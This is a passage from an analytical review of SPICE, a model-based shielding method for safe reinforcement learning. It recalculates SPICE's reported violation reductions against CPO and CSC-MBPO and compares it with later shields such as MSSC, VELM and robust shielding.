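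Two of the theorem's conditions contradict each other if taken literally. One requires the policies to form a vector space and the other requires that space to be bounded, but a vector space contains every multiple of each of its members. Anderson and colleagues presumably mean a bounded part of a vector space.

### Statistical and worst-case guarantees

Anderson and colleagues describe SPICE as, strictly speaking, a statistical approach, because it limits the probability of a violation, whereas a worst-case proof like REVEL's rules violations out. Banerjee and colleagues consider statistical guarantees insufficient for uses such as autonomous driving, where a single failure can be catastrophic. Both kinds of guarantee depend on a model, but experts can examine a hand-written model before the robot first moves.

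Anderson and colleagues argue that earlier statistical methods can behave unsafely either because the policy is unsafe even in the model or because the model is wrong. SPICE removes the first cause, because its shield allows only actions that are provably safe in the model. This is an advantage over training a policy to be safe on average, but it holds only while the error band is wide enough and the inequalities are feasible. When the backup controller takes over, the agent may do something that is unsafe even in the model.

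Wang and Zhu also object that the linear approximation can make SPICE's actions unsafe in the learned model itself. VELM instead fits a simple controller to the neural policy and verifies that controller in the learned model over the whole task. The shield can then fall back on a verified action at every step, as long as the real environment stays within the model's error band.

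## How many violations SPICE prevented, and against which rivals

Because the theorems guarantee little over a long run, the case for SPICE rests mainly on its experiments. Anderson and colleagues used the ten simulated tasks from the REVEL paper. They trained each method nine times per task, with a different random seed each time, and stopped every run after 48 hours. SPICE used its usual five-step horizon.

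Anderson and colleagues compared SPICE with CPO and a safety critic. CPO limits the expected cost of a whole policy, and they used the original implementation by Achiam and colleagues. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' code for the safety critic was not available, so Anderson and colleagues built their own version inside the SPICE program and called it CSC-MBPO. It learns a model and trains its policy as SPICE does, but uses a neural critic instead of the algebra.

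This design isolates the effect of the shield, but it may also weaken the rival. According to Anderson's dissertation, the original critic both filtered actions and changed the policy's training so that the policy would propose fewer risky ones. If CSC-MBPO differs from SPICE only in its shield, as Anderson and colleagues say, its critic only filters actions.

They also tried MPC-RCE, which plans with a learned model, but dropped it because it completed only 162 episodes on average in two days.

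| Task | What counts as unsafe | SPICE | CSC-MBPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | hitting the car in front | 286 | 137 | 684 |
| Car racing | entering a box while driving a lap around it | 1,169 | 1,047 | 2,047 |
| Mountain car | going over the wrong hilltop | 6 | 2,389 | 2,374 |
| Noisy road | speeding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy road 2D | speeding | 31 | 37 | 286 |
| Obstacle | entering a region beside the route | 2 | 124 | 708 |
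| Obstacle 2 | entering a region across the route | 1,861 | 1,773 | 5,592 |
| Pendulum | swinging too fast | 1,211 | 2,610 | 1,933 |
| Road | speeding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road 2D | speeding | 41 | 64 | 103 |

From these counts, Anderson and colleagues calculate that SPICE reduced violations by an average of 89% compared with CPO and 73% compared with CSC-MBPO. They also write that SPICE was safer than CPO on every task, although both had zero violations on two of the ten.

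Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig also compared the agents' paths on a task where a robot must reach a goal without entering a forbidden region. After 300 training episodes, they sampled 100 runs from each method and plotted the worst run from each. SPICE's worst run was safe, but both rivals' worst runs were unsafe.

### Two tasks behind the average

For each task, Anderson and colleagues divided the rival's violations by SPICE's. The headline figures are the geometric means of these ratios, 3.77 for CSC-MBPO and 9.48 for CPO. The means cover eight tasks because the two tasks without violations have no ratio.

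A geometric mean gives every task equal weight, however many violations it involves. SPICE had 122 fewer violations than CSC-MBPO on the obstacle task and 1,399 fewer on the pendulum. But the obstacle task raises the average far more, because CSC-MBPO had 62 times as many violations as SPICE on that task and 2.2 times as many on the pendulum. On mountain car it had 398 times as many.

SPICE's advantage over CSC-MBPO depends largely on these two tasks, mountain car and obstacle. The paper does not give figures without them, but they can be recalculated from its table. On the six remaining tasks, CSC-MBPO has only 1.09 times as many violations as SPICE, so the 73% reduction shrinks to about 8%. CPO still has 2.8 times as many violations as SPICE, and SPICE did better than CPO on each of the six.

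SPICE had 4,607 violations in total, compared with 8,181 for CSC-MBPO and 13,727 for CPO. That is 44% fewer than CSC-MBPO and 66% fewer than CPO. Mountain car accounts for two thirds of the gap between SPICE and CSC-MBPO, and without it SPICE's total is 21% lower than CSC-MBPO's.

SPICE had more violations than CSC-MBPO on three tasks. The differences were 5% on obstacle 2 and 12% on car racing, which may be chance, since the table gives no spread across the nine seeds. On cruise control, however, SPICE had about twice as many. Anderson and colleagues offer two possible explanations:

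- The linear approximation of the environment can be inaccurate, and a richer one might prevent more violations.
- The shield looks only a few steps ahead, whereas a critic estimates long-term risk and may catch an action whose consequences come much later.

The tests of longer horizons showed that these problems are connected. SPICE probably needs a more accurate model before it can benefit from looking further ahead.

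### Conflicting results for CPO

Anderson's dissertation also reports an earlier test of CPO on the same ten tasks, from the evaluation of REVEL. The two sets of results are close on cruise control (673 violations in the REVEL evaluation and 684 in the SPICE one), fairly close on road 2D (71 and 103), and both zero on road. They differ widely on the other seven tasks:

| Task | CPO, SPICE evaluation | CPO, REVEL evaluation |
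|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 3.6 |
| Obstacle | 708 | 1.0 |
| Obstacle 2 | 5,592 | 118.6 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 22.4 |
| Noisy road 2D | 286 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 9,906 |
| Noisy road | 0 | 8,526.4 |

The REVEL evaluation used a different implementation of CPO, from the Safety Gym software, and lowered its tolerance for violations from 25 to 1. A stricter limit could explain the low count on mountain car, but not why CPO went from no violations to more than 8,000 on noisy road.

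The amount of training also differed, because the REVEL runs lasted 100,000 to 400,000 steps, depending on the task, rather than a fixed time. The REVEL counts are averages per run, while the SPICE paper does not specify whether its table gives averages or totals over nine seeds. Even if the table gives totals, CPO had about 264 violations per run on mountain car, still 73 times the REVEL figure.

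If the REVEL counts for CPO replaced those in the SPICE table, CPO would have fewer violations than SPICE on five of the ten tasks, including mountain car and obstacle. That would not be a fair comparison either, because the training differed and the units may have too. But the difference between the two sets of counts means the 89% reduction depends heavily on how the researchers set up CPO.

SPICE's advantage is most doubtful on mountain car. In the REVEL evaluation, even DDPG, a standard learning algorithm with a simple penalty for violations, had no violations on this task. A well-tuned rival may therefore hardly ever violate the safety constraints on mountain car, the task that contributes most to SPICE's average advantage.

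### The cost in reward

Anderson and colleagues describe SPICE's loss of reward as "relatively modest". They report that SPICE came close to CPO in most cases and performed about as well as CSC-MBPO. The paper shows this only as training curves, but a later chapter of Anderson's dissertation gives final rewards for four of the tasks. Higher numbers are better, including for negative values:

| Task | SPICE | CSC-MBPO | CPO |
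|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 445 | 470 | 536 |
| Noisy road 2D | −326 | −330 | −55 |
| Pendulum | −0.371 | −0.321 | −0.005 |
| Road 2D | −527 | −521 | −50 |

On cruise control, SPICE's reward is 17% lower than CPO's, which fits the paper's description of the gap as modest. CPO did far better on the two driving tasks, where the car has to reach a given position without speeding, and those gaps are much harder to call modest.

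SPICE and CSC-MBPO differ only in their shields, so the comparison between them is a good one. They earned similar rewards, so SPICE's symbolic reasoning is probably not the main reason for the loss of reward. Training the policy on simulated experience from a simple model may be part of the reason, but the next method in the dissertation trained its policy on real experience and still scored only −510 on road 2D.

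### A neural shield with fewer violations

That method is Model-Based Shielding with Safety Critics (MSSC), which Anderson developed because SPICE's symbolic model could not handle complex environments. MSSC learns its model with an ensemble of five neural networks. It trains a safety critic and a backup policy together inside this model, so the critic can learn from simulated crashes. The agent follows its main policy in the real environment and switches to the backup policy when the critic predicts too much risk.

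MSSC had fewer violations than SPICE on three of four tasks: 6 against 15 on noisy road 2D, 29 against 64 on the pendulum, and 0 against 24 on road 2D. SPICE did better on cruise control, with 18 against 33. All but four of MSSC's violations happened before it had built its first model, and those four were all on cruise control.

Anderson calls this result somewhat surprising because MSSC trained its main policy entirely on real experience, while SPICE relied mostly on simulated experience and so had fewer chances to crash. He suggests that MSSC did better because its critic considers long-term risk and its neural networks predict the environment more accurately. He and his colleagues had given the same two reasons for SPICE's loss to CSC-MBPO. But MSSC's safety depends on an unverified critic, so it gives up SPICE's proof that each action is safe in the model.

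The counts in this test are much lower than in the original experiment, and the dissertation does not explain why. SPICE's violations on cruise control, for example, fell from 286 to 18. But CSC-MBPO had about 1.2 times as many violations as SPICE on these four tasks in both experiments, by the same geometric mean (again a recalculation). This suggests a small but repeatable advantage for SPICE when mountain car and obstacle are left out.

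### VELM's comparison with SPICE

Wang and Zhu independently tested SPICE against VELM, their method for verifying a controller in a learned model over the whole task. VELM builds its model by symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data. The formula can combine arithmetic with sines and cosines, so it can describe a swinging pole's motion without a linear approximation. VELM then sets an error band wide enough to cover every transition recorded so far.

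The tests covered six of SPICE's ten tasks, three versions of balancing a pole on a cart, and a seven-variable model of a molecular network. Over five seeds, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE. Almost all of VELM's violations came from the first, unshielded policy.

SPICE's shield also intervened far more often:

| Task | SPICE | VELM |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 78% | 23% |
| Obstacle | 70% | 11% |
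| Obstacle 2 | 34% | 26% |
| Car racing | 44% | 17% |
| Road 2D | 18% | 3% |
| Pendulum | 0% | 7% |
| Cart and pole | 81% | 12% |
| Cart and pole, moving | 55% | 16% |
| Cart and pole, swinging | 78% | 1% |
| Molecular network | 79% | 49% |

On average, SPICE changed the policy's action at 54% of steps, while VELM did so at 17%. Wang and Zhu report that SPICE earned substantially less reward than an unshielded agent, which they attribute to its frequent interventions. On the molecular network, SPICE had almost no violations, but its shield overrode the policy so often that the policy could not reach a high reward.

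A high intervention rate does not guarantee safety either. SPICE intervened at more than half of all steps on the cart-and-pole tasks, yet it had many more violations than VELM. Wang and Zhu again blame the linear approximation, which can also make the shield block harmless actions.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the original SPICE. Wang and Zhu write that all their model-based rivals, including SPICE, used neural networks to learn the environment. But Anderson and colleagues used piecewise-linear regression in their experiments, and Wang and Zhu do not say which code they ran. If they replaced the model, some of the gap may come from that change. The comparison would still be useful evidence about SPICE's general approach, which allows different kinds of model, but weaker evidence about the version in the ICLR paper.

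VELM also needs a reasonably short formula that describes the environment well, and a simple controller that the program can find and verify from every permitted starting state. The extra computation was manageable in these tests, with model learning taking about 9% of the running time and building the shield about 28%. VELM builds its shield once for each new policy, while SPICE solves optimisation problems at every step.

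### Newer shields and what they assume

SPICE replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, even if a different action would make more progress on the task. Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding, by Banerjee and colleagues, including Dillig, takes task progress into account when choosing the replacement. When the policy proposes an action from which the backup policy could not recover, a planner searches five steps ahead for a better one. It adds up the rewards along each possible path and uses the agent's neural network to estimate the reward beyond those five steps. The backup policy must be able to bring the agent to safety from every state along the path.

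For example, if an obstacle blocks a robot's way, an ordinary backup policy brakes, and the robot may get stuck. The planner can steer around the obstacle, and the policy learns from this detour. In eight tasks with moving obstacles, the new shield intervened an average of 24.7 times per episode, compared with 124.1 for standard model predictive shielding.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the reward lost through these replacements shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead, provided it has unlimited time to search. But the rate depends on the discount factor, and at 0.99, looking five steps ahead reduces the bound by only about 5%. The method also needs a backup policy and a perfect, deterministic model of the environment, so it does not solve the problem of unknown dynamics, which SPICE was designed to handle. The planner took about 0.4 seconds each time the shield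 intervened, which would be too slow for many robots without faster code.

Besides SPICE's successor by Ambadkar and colleagues, two other shields from 2026 work with learned or uncertain models. Goodall's addresses SPICE's difficulty in judging where its model is reliable by using Gaussian processes, which give a range of likely outcomes with each prediction. The range is wide where the agent has little data and narrows as it collects more. The shield projects this uncertainty over a fixed number of steps under the user's backup controller. It allows the policy's action only if the agent would very probably stay safe and return to the controller's safe region.

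Goodall tested agents on versions of several SPICE tasks but did not test SPICE itself. The agents had some violations early in training, while the model was still poorly calibrated, but none at the end. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, stayed upright and collected the full reward for doing so, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot.

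SPICE also assumes a limit on large model errors that it cannot establish from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead uses samples to estimate a range for each relevant transition probability. The ranges contain the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence, and the shield assumes the worst probabilities within them.

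The shield also tracks how much risk the agent may still take. Suppose the remaining allowance is 5%, and an action could lead to a state with an unavoidable 20% risk of failure. If, based on the data, the chance of reaching that state could be as high as 30%, the worst-case risk is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, so the agent may not choose the action with certainty. It may still choose it with probability up to 5/6 if the alternative carries no risk. If more data lower the limit to 20%, the worst-case risk falls to 4%, and the shield allows the action without restriction.

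Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows is safe under all the probabilities in the ranges, and that it allows every policy with this property. SPICE's shield lacks the second guarantee because its approximations can rule out safe actions. But Hamel-De le Court's shield needs data or a simulator before the agent starts learning. It also needs a finite description of everything relevant to safety, which somebody would first have to produce for a robot with continuous positions and velocities.
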